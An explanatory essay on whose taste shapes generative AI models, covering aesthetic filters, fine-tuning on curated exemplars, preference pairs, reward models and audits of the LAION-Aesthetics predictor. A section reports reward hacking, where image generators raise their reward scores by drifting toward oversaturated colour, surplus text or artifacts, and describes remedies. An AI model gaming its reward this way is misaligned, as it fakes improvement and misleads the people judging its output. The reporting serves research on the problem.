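# Whose taste AI models learn when experts or platforms choose the examples of good work

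## What does it mean to define good output by example?

To improve a generative AI model, developers need a way to tell better outputs from worse ones. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct, but no such test exists for a poster, a short story or a photograph. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, under which a domain is creative when the worth of its products is decided by a field of people, such as editors, juries or voters, rather than by criteria fixed beforehand.

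Without a test for good output, developers define it by pointing to works ("more like these") or to judges ("whatever these people would pick"). An exemplar is a work that a developer shows to a model, or to a judge of models, as an example of good output. The reference set is the collection of exemplars that anchors training or evaluation, and curation is choosing what goes into it. An annotator is a person whose ratings or choices become training or test data. Anthropic pointed to judges when it advertised its Claude Opus 4.7 model as "more tasteful". In Axios' *AI's taste test*, a spokesperson explained that the outputs come closer to "what an experienced practitioner in that domain would consider great work", but did not specify which practitioner.

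Spangher and colleagues tested how well a standard can be written down as explicit criteria, using 2.8 million texts from seven fields, each with a real-world outcome such as an acceptance, a prize or a count of upvotes. They used software to search for criteria that predicted the outcomes, turned the criteria into programs and written rubrics, and compared these with a model trained directly on the texts and their outcomes. The criteria recovered 57% of the signal that the directly trained model found for crowd-rated stories, and all of it for expert-curated best-of lists. So examples can contain information that a rubric misses, though how much depends on who chose them. The dataset contains only text, and the percentages may well differ for images.

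### Where the choices come from

Some developers hire professional designers, photographers or writers to rate outputs or pick good work. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) had 28 professionals from 13 countries compare AI-made advertisements, web pages and product videos. All 28 professionals came from Contra, the freelancer network where most of the paper's authors work.

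Institutions are another source of examples. Prize juries, museums, publishers and journals have long sorted good work from bad, and a developer can use their selections. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), for example, anchored a training signal for writing to published papers, prize-winning fiction and encyclopedia articles.

The remaining source is platform users, who vote, follow, like and repost. *Fine-T2I* (2026), an open dataset for training image models, takes its photographs from sites where photographers and other creators upload and curate pictures, on the reasoning that people there have already used aesthetic judgment.

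Hired professionals answer a question from the developer, whereas juries and platform users made their choices earlier and for their own reasons. A jury may have wanted to reward a career, and a user may have upvoted a picture because a friend took it. Spangher and colleagues call such judgments "found" as opposed to "elicited", and argue in their favor that people also learn a field's norms by watching what it rewards. But a developer who uses found judgments inherits the other reasons along with the taste. Software often makes the immediate choice, but its scores are usually based on earlier human ratings.

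### Craft and taste

Any judgment of a design mixes craft with taste. Craft is what people in a trade can check and mostly agree on. On a concert poster, that includes whether the text is legible, whether the singer has five fingers on each hand, and whether the date stands out more than the sponsor's logo. Taste concerns direction, mood and risk, such as whether the poster should look like a fashion spread or a ransom note.

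Hopkins and colleagues found that professionals agreed more about whether an output followed the request than about its visual appeal. One advertising image struck one professional as "editorial and stylish" and another as heavy and cheap-looking. Agreement also changed as work advanced from first ideas to near-finished pieces. On Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), agreement about web landing pages fell from 0.484 to 0.333, because by the last stage every page worked and raters fell back on personal preference. For advertising images it rose from 0.345 to 0.549, as the comments turned to typography and production constraints. These figures are rough, since each field had only about five raters, and Hopkins and colleagues say that the ratings don't divide cleanly into objective and subjective.

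What counts as good work also depends on the genre. Designers of San Francisco concert posters in the late 1960s deliberately bent their lettering until people could barely read it, so a checker for legible text would fail their posters.

### One poster, from training data to finished image

Suppose someone types "a poster for a music festival" into an image generator and adds nothing else. The prompt leaves nearly everything open, including whether the poster should be a photograph or a drawing, neon or newsprint gray, crowded or bare. Other people's preferences fill these gaps, and most of them shaped the generator long before this person used it.

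Before an image model starts learning from an enormous pool of captioned pictures, developers clean the pool. *Lens* (2026), a report on a model with a training pool of about 800 million images, lists nine cleaning steps, including removing corrupted files and duplicates. One step uses an aesthetic predictor, a model that gives each picture a single score meant to measure how good it looks, and discards pictures that score below 3. Other steps remove pictures that are blurry, too dark or too bright. A smudged photocopied gig flyer could fail any of these tests. This stage reflects the preferences of the people whose ratings shaped the predictor and the engineer who set the cutoff.

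In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, which describes how the image company Krea built its model, Lee, Millon and colleagues object to filtering images by quality and aesthetic scores because blur or softness may be an artist's choice. They do use these scores once training reaches higher resolutions, but only to remove extremely poor images, so a scorer still determines which images are that poor.

Next, in fine-tuning on exemplars, the developer trains the general model further on a small reference set so that its output comes to resemble the set. The set is small only in relative terms. *SeFi-Image* (2026) describes one of around 650,000 images, which had to pass automatic scores for aesthetics, composition and subject clarity, among other things. A subject-clarity score could exclude many real festival posters, which are crammed with band names and have no clear subject. *Fine-T2I* used the same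 predictor as the *Lens* developers to filter photographs that a platform's users had already selected, and kept only the 168,424 that scored 6.5 or more. Lee and colleagues selected their fine-tuning images by hand, aiming to bias the model toward "aesthetically desirable directions". If the posters in such a set mostly have sunset gradients and tidy symmetry, a festival poster requested without a specified style will tend to have them too, whereas a set chosen by a curator who loved woodcuts would influence the poster differently.

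The next stage uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of two outputs for one request, such as two festival posters, and a record of which one an annotator preferred. Training on many pairs is meant to make outputs like the preferred ones more likely relative to outputs like the rejected ones. At Krea, the last round of pairs comes entirely from in-house annotators who know the model's quirks, so that round reflects the preferences of a few colleagues. Other pipelines replace the annotator with a program. *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes taking an existing high-quality image, generating a second one from the same prompt, and using several scoring models to pick the winner.

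In *PosterReward*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the automatic method to produce 70,000 pairs of posters. Three large AI models judged each candidate pair twice, in swapped order the second time, because the models tended to favor whichever poster came first.

Pairs can also be used to train a reward model, which learns to score outputs. The generator produces a batch of festival posters, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the generator toward whatever scored well. Lee and colleagues combine several scores. One rewards correctly rendered text and another penalizes extra fingers and malformed limbs, which are matters of craft. A separate aesthetic score, which they call inherently subjective, comes from a model fine-tuned on the previous stage's preference data, so the colleagues' taste influences the festival posters a second time.

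A test by Lai and colleagues shows how much it matters whose preferences a reward model has learned. They showed pairs of fairly good posters to four professional annotators and kept the pairs on which at least three agreed. Five earlier reward models, built for images in general, picked the professionals' winner between 41% and 53% of the time, which is about chance. The reward model trained on poster pairs reached 86%. These posters came from the same generators as its training data, which gave it an advantage, but it did as well on posters from other generators, where the older models scored between 60% and 73%. A score learned from general pictures evidently carries over badly to posters. The 86% still calls for some caution because the test excluded pairs that split the annotators evenly, where taste probably matters most.

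Experts can shape a reward without supplying any of its scores. In *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward for web page designs combines automatic measurements of the finished page, rubric scores and a tournament between candidate designs. A panel of experts decides which of these signals the reward can include, without knowing where the designs came from.

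The user's six words enter only at this stage, and they may not reach the image model as typed. Krea uses a second model, called a prompt expander, to rewrite a short request as a rich description. It might add that the festival takes place at dusk, in the style of a 1970s screen print. Lee and colleagues report that expanders can converge on a single safe "house style" that scores well. To counter this, the researchers also rewarded variety among the images made from one prompt. When they lowered the weight of that reward too far, the variety quickly collapsed.

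Grading is the last place where a preference enters. Design benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, often measure output against human-made work. In *PosterMELD* (2026), which deals with academic posters, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scores only 0.047 points below the human reference on content but 0.589 points below it on aesthetics. Grading scales also contain preferences. In *PosterOmni* (2026), the top grade for design quality describes a poster that is, among other things, "highly effective commercially", a criterion that suits posters for a ticketed festival better than posters for a free one in a park.

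AI models do much of this grading, and how well they do it seems to depend on whether they score one piece of work or compare two. *PosterIQ* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had models score single posters out of ten, and the scores often failed to separate strong designs from weak ones. In Lai and colleagues' side-by-side test, GPT-5 chose the professionals' winner 83% of the time. A benchmark doesn't change a model by itself, but developers consult benchmarks when they decide which version to release and what to fix next.

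### Defaults and limits

A user who dislikes the first, glossy poster can ask for another with torn paper, two colors and hand lettering. If the model makes it, the glossy style was a default, which is what the model produces when the request doesn't specify a style. The user can override a default with words or a reference image. If every poster is smooth and luminous whatever the user writes, the model has a limit. Scoring can also create a limit. The model may be able to make the torn-paper poster, but a reward model or benchmark may give it a low score, so the next round of training steers the model away from that style.

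The stages probably differ in whether they set defaults or limits. A prompt expander mostly sets defaults, since a more detailed request leaves it less to fill in. Filtering is more likely to set limits, because a model can't easily produce what was rare in its training data. Fine-tuning and reward training could do either, depending on how much they change the model. In the post that launched its model, Krea (2026) complains of limits in other companies' products, which it describes as inclined to the "polished, safe, and nice" and resistant to expressive styles. Krea was selling an alternative, so this is weak evidence about its competitors.

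Its engineers' report is more useful for understanding how a default style might become fixed. Lee and colleagues saw that a model training on preference pairs could widen the gap in likelihood between preferred and rejected images by making both less likely, and so drift away from the broad range of images it had first learned. They report that this drift produced visual artifacts late in training. Rarer styles might also disappear, but images made from bare prompts can't show whether they have, because those images reveal only the default. Testing for this requires asking for the photocopied flyer, in detail and more than once, then checking both whether the model can make it and what score it gets.

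## How does a small set of chosen examples change what a model makes?

Filtering, fine-tuning and reward training can each remove a style, such as the photocopied flyer, from a model's output. Filtering is the easiest to understand because the arithmetic is simple.

### Score filters

Suppose an aesthetic predictor scores photographs from two traditions whose photographers are equally skilled by their own standards. Within each tradition, the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread. But the predictor learned mostly from people who knew the first tradition, and it scores photographs from the second tradition half a standard deviation lower on average. This gap is modest enough that a random photograph from the second tradition would still outscore a random one from the first about 36% of the time.

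Now suppose a developer who wants only the best photographs keeps those that score at least two standard deviations above the first tradition's mean. That cutoff keeps 2.28% of the first tradition's photographs. It is two and a half standard deviations above the second tradition's mean, so it keeps only 0.62% of that tradition's photographs. From a pool with a million photographs of each, the developer gets about 22,800 from the first and 6,200 from the second, a ratio of about 3.7 to 1.

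The imbalance depends heavily on how strict the cut is:

| Cut, in standard deviations from the first tradition's mean | Kept from the first | Kept from the second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 below | 97.7% | 93.3% | 1.05 to 1 |
| At the mean | 50% | 30.9% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 1 above | 15.9% | 6.7% | 2.4 to 1 |
| 2 above | 2.28% | 0.62% | 3.7 to 1 |
| 3 above | 0.13% | 0.02% | 5.8 to 1 |

So a filter that removes only terrible images, as Krea's does, barely changes the balance between the two traditions, even if its scorer is biased. The same scorer shifts the balance much more when a developer uses it to select only the best images. The second tradition ends up with an even smaller share if the pool is uneven to begin with. If that tradition started as a tenth of the pool, the cut at two standard deviations would leave it with about 3% of the selected set.

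The half-point gap is hypothetical, and real scores may not be normally distributed. If extreme scores were more common than in a bell curve, the ratio would grow more slowly or level off. A lower average could also reflect real differences in craft, such as bad scans.

Still, developers do run into this problem. In *Alchemist*, Startsev, Ustyuzhanin and colleagues (2025) describe building a fine-tuning set at the technology company Yandex. They had to tune one filter's cutoff by experiment to avoid a bias toward narrow subjects such as architecture and interiors, even though the filter measured distortions and artifacts, which seems purely a matter of craft. *Fine-T2I* concedes that automatic scorers "can behave unpredictably on professional photography", since one number doesn't always capture subtle composition or lighting.

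### A thousand answers and two thousand photographs

In 2023 two papers from Meta argued that fine-tuning on very few exemplars was enough to change what a model makes.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a language model with 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 prompts and answers. They took 600 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction, and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the remaining 200 answers themselves, in a deliberately uniform tone.

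The researchers relied partly on platform votes for this selection, but they kept only the popular answers that fit their own idea of an assistant. They took top-rated answers from Stack Exchange, then dropped any that were shorter than 1,200 characters, longer than 4,096, or written in the first person, to match the style of a helpful AI assistant. On Reddit, they noticed that witty or sarcastic replies often beat informative ones, so they picked by hand from the most upvoted posts.

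Crowd workers then compared the resulting model with others on 300 prompts. They rated its answers equal to or better than those of GPT-4, the leading model of the time, in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than those of an OpenAI model trained on human feedback in 65%. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 sample conversations to the training set, the share of excellent replies in live chats rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, although they tried only ten chats with each version.

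Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis to explain such large effects. Under this hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, its first and largest round of training, and later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. If so, the model could already write in many ways, and the 1,000 answers taught it which one to use.

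Four months later, Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023) made a parallel argument about images in *Emu*. They started with billions of pictures and used automatic filters, including an aesthetic score and a check for images with a lot of text, to cut them to a few hundred million. Further filters, one of which counted likes, left 200,000. Annotators with general training then picked 20,000, and specialists who knew the principles of photography picked the final 2,000. The specialists could therefore choose only among pictures that had already passed the engineers' cutoffs, the filter based on platform users' likes, and the first annotators' selection.

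The unusually explicit guidelines for photorealistic images call for professional composition (such as the "rule of thirds", which places the subject off-center), angled light, vibrant colors, strong contrast and an uncluttered background. Annotators are told to avoid monochromatic images and to consider whether a picture is among the best they have ever seen of its subject. A grainy black-and-white photograph of a crowded street would fail several of these tests. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion is "subjective and culturally dependent" and expect the method to work for other aesthetics too.

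After the model was fine-tuned on 2,000 chosen images, annotators preferred its images to those it made before fine-tuning 82.9% of the time on a standard set of prompts and 91.2% of the time on prompts based on what real users ask for. The first 100 images accounted for more than four-fifths of the improvement in its win rate against SDXL, a strong public model of the time. The model won 24.8% of those comparisons before fine-tuning, 60.3% with 100 chosen images, 63.2% with 1,000, and 67.0% with all 2,000.

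Dai and colleagues suspect that a well-trained model can already make beautiful pictures and that fine-tuning merely restricts it to them. They fine-tuned for at most 15,000 steps of 64 images each, so the model could train on each of the 2,000 pictures up to 480 times. They stopped there because longer training would have damaged the model's ability to depict things in general.

A couple of thousand pictures, chosen largely on photographic principles, also changed how the model draws sketches and cartoons. Annotators again preferred the fine-tuned model on prompts for these and other stylized pictures, which Dai and colleagues count as a success. But their check for lost generality measured only whether images still matched the prompt. It would not detect whether the matching images had become less varied, for example if every sketch were now vivid and high-contrast.

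### What came after

Startsev and colleagues say that a fine-tuning stage of this kind became standard in leading image models after *Emu*. At Yandex, they replaced most of the human selection with a model. They scored 1,000 images by hand and sorted them into better and worse groups. They then gave an existing image generator a prompt containing words such as "artistic", "aesthetic" and "complex", and looked for patterns in its internal activity that separated the two groups. They used those patterns to rank about 300 million images and kept the top 3,350.

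That is roughly one image in 90,000. In the example with two traditions, a cut that strict would give a ratio of about 10 to 1, though a bell curve is unreliable that far from its center. The research team's judgments on 1,000 pictures also determined the ranking of 300 million.

Startsev and colleagues fine-tuned five public models on the chosen examples. Expert annotators found the fine-tuned models' images more attractive than the original models' in 57% to 69% of comparisons, and more complex, meaning richer in detail and content, in 67% to 81%. The researchers had selected partly for complexity, and the models' images became busier to match, probably busier than a designer who likes empty space would want. Annotators also saw more defects in the largest model's images, which won only 41% of comparisons on that criterion. The researchers think crowded scenes give a model more chances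 to make mistakes.

The set also beat an equally large one drawn from a public collection that developers had filtered with the LAION aesthetic predictor, as well as larger versions of itself with about 7,000 and 19,000 images. More images helped in *Emu*, but Dai and colleagues compared random subsets of one hand-picked collection, whereas Startsev and colleagues got their larger sets by lowering their standard for inclusion. Together the results suggest that a set's consistency matters more than its size. If so, adding a few odd pictures at the end would be a poor way to add variety.

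The sets of chosen examples have since grown. *Visual Generation in the New Era*, a 2026 survey, puts the expert-curated data for the last phase of fine-tuning at 100,000 to a million images, though it too concludes that a little expert-quality data at the end has a "disproportionate impact" on what users notice. Part of this data now teaches specific skills, such as rendering text in two languages or keeping a face the same across poses, so the larger figure doesn't mean that taste has become harder to teach.

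For text, later work has narrowed the hypothesis behind *LIMA*. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared training on the 1,000 *LIMA* examples with 1,000 examples of a particular task. The task examples led to far better results on mathematics and multi-step reasoning questions. Evidently a thousand general examples can teach a model how an answer should look without making it much better at finding the answer.

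*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes the idea more exact by measuring the length of the program someone must add to a pre-trained model to get good performance on a task. For mathematics, translation and following instructions, a few kilobytes (less than a page or two of plain text) can be enough. Pre-training makes good performance possible, but often only with programs of megabytes or gigabytes, and later training shortens them drastically. Neither paper tested taste, but if selecting a style of answering takes so little information, selecting a style of lighting a photograph may not take much more.

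### When a model games its reward

A reward model scores a generator's output many times, so even a slight bias in the reward model can repeatedly influence what the generator makes. This can lead to reward hacking, where the scores go up but the images don't get better.

*Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a common training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model produces a group of outputs for one prompt, and the method adjusts each output's score by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation. If four festival posters score 21, 22, 22 and 23, their adjusted scores are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training then makes the last poster more likely and the first less likely. If the reward model gives slightly higher scores to saturated color, the more saturated posters get higher adjusted scores in group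 after group, and the generator drifts toward neon colors whether or not anyone likes them.

*The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that image generators trained with PickScore, a widely used reward model that learned from people's choices between images, produce oversaturated color. It also reports that rewards that check lettering make generators emphasize text too much. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that many reward models push generators toward images full of visual artifacts, and that combining several rewards only partly helps.

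One remedy for reward hacking is a penalty that keeps the generator close to how it was before training, but this tends to block improvement too. In a test by Mao and colleagues, the base model had an average PickScore of 21.70. Training raised it to 21.84 with such a penalty and to 22.82 without it.

### Reference works as the reward

Mao and colleagues proposed a different remedy, Adv-GRPO, in November 2025. The method alternates between training the generator and correcting the reward model with a reference set.

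The generator tries to maximize the usual GRPO objective, averaged over prompts, images and the steps by which it makes each image:

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL

Here A is the adjusted score from the group comparison, and r is the probability of a step under the updated model divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function limits r to a narrow band around 1, so no single update changes the model too much. KL measures how far the model has moved, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized.

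The reward model, meanwhile, acts as a discriminator, which is a model that learns to tell two groups of images apart. It tries to minimize

−E[log R(reference image)] − E[log(1 − R(generated image))]

where E means the average and R is the score, between 0 and 1. The first term is small when references score near 1, and the second is small when generated images score near 0.

With a preference model such as PickScore, Mao and colleagues make this correction only when the generated images score higher on average than the references. They treat that as a sign of possible reward hacking and retrain the reward model. This makes sense only if the references are better. If people preferred the generated images, the higher average would still trigger retraining, and the reward model would learn to score those images lower.

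What would a perfect discriminator reward? Take one style of image, and call its share of the references p_ref and its share of the model's output p_model. If the discriminator gives the style a score of D, the style contributes this much to the total that the discriminator wants to maximize:

p_ref × log D + p_model × log(1 − D)

The best D is where the slope is zero, so p_ref/D = p_model/(1 − D). Rearranging gives

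D = p_ref/(p_ref + p_model)

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) proved this in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, the paper that introduced training a generator against a discriminator.

Suppose photocopied flyers make up 2% of the reference posters and 10% of the model's posters. Their score is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.10), or 0.17. If glossy posters with sunset gradients make up 30% of the reference posters and 10% of the model's, they score 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10), or 0.75. A style scores high when the curators included it more often than the model makes it, whatever anyone thinks of the individual posters.

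As the model makes fewer flyers, their score rises, and it reaches 0.5 when flyers fall to 2% of the output. Training then stops pushing their share down. In the ideal case, the model ends up with the same mix of styles as the reference set. By contrast, a generator trained only to maximize a fixed reward would make its top-scoring style every time. References therefore help minority styles that the curators included, but a style they left out scores 0 however rarely the model makes it.

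Much of this pressure should fall on the model's defaults, the styles it uses when a prompt doesn't specify one. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each image's score, so if a user asks for a photocopied flyer and all the images in the group are equally flyer-like, their low scores cancel out. If the prompt says only "a poster for a music festival", the few flyers in the group score below the glossy posters, and training makes flyers less likely. In practice, some flyers would be glossier than others and score higher, so training would still favor gloss even when the user asks for a flyer.

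### Where the ideal breaks down

The formula assumes a discriminator with unlimited capacity that is fully trained at every step. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that this would take too much computation and that, with a finite set of examples, the discriminator would overfit. Mao and colleagues adjust only the last two layers of PickScore's image-processing part. They also report that generated images scored higher than the references throughout training, but an ideal discriminator would never score them higher on average. Either the adapted reward model stayed far from the ideal, or the reported curves show scores from the original model.

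Their other main version doesn't follow the formula. It replaces PickScore with a small classifier on top of DINO, a general vision model that learned from images without human labels. The classifier is trained with a hinge loss, which stops penalizing it once references score above 1 and generated images score below −1. Between those limits the loss is linear, so the best score is always at one of them. *KGAN* (2017) shows that an ideal discriminator under this loss gives only the sign of the difference between a style's share of the references and its share of the generated images. Flyers, at 2% of the references and 10% of the generated images, would get −1, the same score as a style at 9% and 10%. The ideal score therefore shows which styles the model overproduces, but not by how much. A real classifier's scores change less abruptly, but they still shouldn't be read as proportions such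 as 0.17 or 0.75.

The discriminator also can't distinguish the differences that matter from those that don't. It is trained to separate references from generated images, and it can use any difference that helps, including a texture that no curator thought about.

### Do references help?

Reference images seem to reduce reward hacking. With them, Mao and colleagues' model reached a PickScore of 22.78, practically the same as the 22.82 of Flow-GRPO, a comparable method that doesn't use them, yet human experts preferred the images from Mao and colleagues' model.

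The abstract reports a 70.0% win rate over Flow-GRPO in image quality, but the introduction reports the same figure for aesthetics. Quality is probably correct, because the results section matches the abstract. Mao and colleagues define quality as fidelity, coherence and freedom from artifacts, which is mostly craft, and aesthetics as visual appeal and artistic composition. The 70.0% is therefore better evidence that references prevent ugly errors than that they improve taste. On aesthetics, the DINO version beat the untouched base model 72.4% of the time.

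The number of judgments is also unclear. The main text describes 12 experts and 12,000 judgments, while an appendix describes three experts per question and 300 annotations, which may be the count for each of ten comparisons. If each comparison rests on 100 prompts, chance could shift a 70% result by about nine points either way, which would still leave it well above half. The experts also calibrated their standards together beforehand, which will have hidden some disagreement.

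Two other groups reached similar conclusions. In *AdaGen*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to choose an image generator's settings and found that fixed rewards rose while fidelity and variety fell. A discriminator that kept learning from real images gave a better balance. In *FAIL*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a generator directly on a popular preference score, and it followed prompts less well than a version trained on reference images alone. Training on both the preference score and the reference images recovered some of the loss on one prompt-following test and all of it on another.

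Some defenses don't use admired work as a reference. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) penalizes particular known tricks, such as adding garbled text that nobody requested. To detect gradual drift, it also compares each new image with a reference image that the original model, frozen before this training, makes from the same prompt. This comparison can stop a model from picking up a new habit, but it adds no new taste and leaves the old model's habits as the baseline.

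### Taste at second hand

Mao and colleagues made their main reference images with Qwen-Image, a generator from the Chinese company Alibaba, rather than getting them from photographers or designers. They generated eight images for each prompt and used those as the examples of high quality. Any preferences that went into Qwen-Image could therefore pass into the new model, and someone who inspected only the new model's training would find no record of the people who held those preferences.

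Mao and colleagues found that 200 reference images worked as well as 1,000 on a measure of similarity to the references, although both improved only slightly on the base model (from 0.592 to about 0.62). When they used anime or science-fiction images instead, the generator moved toward those styles, at least in the samples they show, so the method apparently passes on whichever taste its user supplies.

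Ma and colleagues also borrowed their examples, 13,000 "expert" images from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one per prompt. They warn that the new model will reproduce any biases in those images. Their best version scored 11.28 overall on an automatic preference measure, compared with 10.43 for the base model. The gains were largest for categories such as plants, food and "others", but scores fell from 10.32 to 10.16 for arts and from 11.24 to 9.59 for science.

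## Whose taste did audits find in widely used quality filters?

Few developers publish the ratings behind their filters, so it is usually hard to trace a model's taste to particular people. Researchers have done so, at least in part, for two influential filters: the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which scores images, and the text filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. OpenAI described the text filter in enough detail for others to rebuild it.

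### The people behind the image scores

LAION is a nonprofit that Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher, founded in 2021. It released LAION-5B, a public list of 5.86 billion web images with captions. In *LAION-Aesthetics*, Schuhmann (2022) describes ranking the 2.37 billion images with English captions. He trained a model to predict how people would rate an image from 1 to 10 when asked how much they liked it. About 600 million images scored 5 or more, and the developers of Stable Diffusion, an influential open image generator, trained its first version on them. Only 625,000 images, or about one in 3,800, scored 6.5 or more.

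The predictor uses CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions, to turn each picture into a list of numbers. It then multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. Because CLIP's numbers largely describe what a picture shows, the subject can probably affect the score as easily as the composition or lighting can.

In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced the ratings to three collections:

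| Collection | Images | Who rated them | Average ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | Users of a photography contest site | 210 |
| SAC | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1.5 |

AVA (Aesthetic Visual Analysis) comes from DPChallenge, an English-language website where photographers enter themed contests and vote on the entries. SAC (Simulacra Aesthetic Captions) consists of AI-generated pictures that users of a chat bot made and rated. Schuhmann collected LAION-Logos to improve the scoring of images that contain lettering. Taylor and colleagues found the dataset only through an unlisted video that he had posted in LAION's chat group.

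AVA supplied about 60% of the images, SAC 34% and LAION-Logos 6%, but individual raters had very unequal influence. The predictor learned from each image's average score, which came from about 210 votes for an AVA photograph but only one rating for most SAC pictures. If each image counted equally in training, one SAC rating carried about as much weight as 175 AVA votes. In *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions*, Biderman counts just over 176,000 SAC ratings, and Taylor and colleagues found that the 50 most active users gave 87.4% of them. Those 50 people therefore supplied roughly 30% of the scores that the predictor learned from.

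Schuhmann made some of the design choices by eye. Other versions of the predictor matched people's ratings slightly better, but he kept the simplest one because its ranking of LAION-5B looked best to him. In the video, he says he used each collection once because that suited his "subjective taste". Taylor and colleagues conclude that he designed the predictor to the taste of one white, western man. That overstates his part, since every version he compared was trained on other people's ratings. He asked for volunteers to improve on his work, but LAION had released no successor by January 2026.

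Most of the raters probably lived in North America or Europe, but nobody surveyed them. For AVA, Taylor and colleagues infer this from the site's language and because less than a third of the world's population was online at the time. *Models All The Way Down*, by Buschek and Thorp, has more direct evidence. Of the site's 50 most active reviewers, 41 gave a location, and 95% of those were in the US, Canada or Europe. The 50 had written more than 7.5 million reviews, but even if every one were an AVA vote, they would make up only about 14% of AVA's roughly 54 million votes, so the location of the other voters is still a guess, though a reasonable one.

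SAC's makers warn that its raters were mostly western AI developers and enthusiasts with a taste for fantasy and the "nerdy". Caldas Vianna (2023) objected in *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste* that such ratings reflect a very specific cultural capital, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for the knowledge, manners and credentials that bring status in cultural matters. He called for ratings from people who don't use image generators, or even computers.

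The votes in AVA also measure something different from what the predictor is supposed to measure, because DPChallenge voters judged how well a photograph suited a contest theme. The theme affected the score. In *AVA*, Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin (2012) report that contests called "Despair", "Fear" and "Pain" were among those with the lowest average votes, at about 4.8 out of 10. A model trained on these scores could learn to rate gloomy pictures lower.

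Murray and colleagues also noticed that voters disagreed most about unconventional photographs. They published the full spread of votes for each image so that others could study the disagreement, but Schuhmann's predictor learned only the average. An odd photograph that half the voters love and half hate can have the same average as one that everybody finds ordinary.

### What the captions show

To see what the predictor selects, Taylor and colleagues compared the 625,000 images that scored 6.5 or more with all 1.2 billion that scored at least 4.5. They started with the captions and used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures whether a word and an outcome occur together more often than chance would predict:

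PMI = log [ P(word and top score) / (P(word) × P(top score)) ]

About one image in 1,920 made the top set. If a word appeared in 1.92 million captions, about 1,000 of those images would be in the top set by chance. If 2,000 of them were there, the ratio of actual to expected images would be 2, and the PMI, with a natural logarithm, would be 0.69. If 500 were there, the PMI would be −0.69. A PMI of 0 means that images with the word in their captions made the top set at the same rate as images overall.

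Of the identity terms that Taylor and colleagues tested, "woman" and "women" had the highest PMI. Images with captions mentioning men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims made the top set less often than chance would predict, while those with captions mentioning Hindus, Buddhists or Christians made it more often. The top set has 15,706 captions that mention women, 102 with "gay", 20 with "lesbian" and none with "non-binary".

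Taylor and colleagues connect the result for women to the "male gaze", the tradition in western art of picturing women for a male viewer. In AVA, four of the five contests with the most votes per photograph involved nudes or lingerie. This is only a hint of the male gaze, because the number of votes doesn't show whether voters gave those photographs higher scores.

Captions are also a poor guide to who appears in a picture. Images with captions mentioning Asian or African people made the top set more often than those mentioning Europeans. The predictor may score these images higher, or, as Taylor and colleagues point out, people may rarely mention whiteness in a caption because they take it for granted. The study's search for "white" would also have matched captions about white snow and black-and-white photographs.

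LAION took its captions from alt text, hidden text meant to help blind people use a website. Buschek and Thorp found that shop owners often fill it with search terms, such as the name of a swimwear brand, instead of describing the picture. A caption that mentions women might therefore indicate a fashion photograph.

PMI can't separate a preference for women from a preference for the kinds of pictures women tend to appear in. More than half of the top set comes from 25 web domains, including several where independent artists and photographers show or sell work. If those sites have many portraits of women, the predictor could produce the same pattern by favoring polished portraits. Scoring similar portraits of women and men would be a better test.

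### Paintings, pots and Paris streets

Museum collections come with better labels. Taylor and colleagues scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, and only 177 of them reached 6.5. None came from the departments of Egyptian art, Islamic art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. These are the results for some of the museum's 19 departments:

| Department | Images | Median score | Scored 6 or more | Scored 6.5 or more |
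|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

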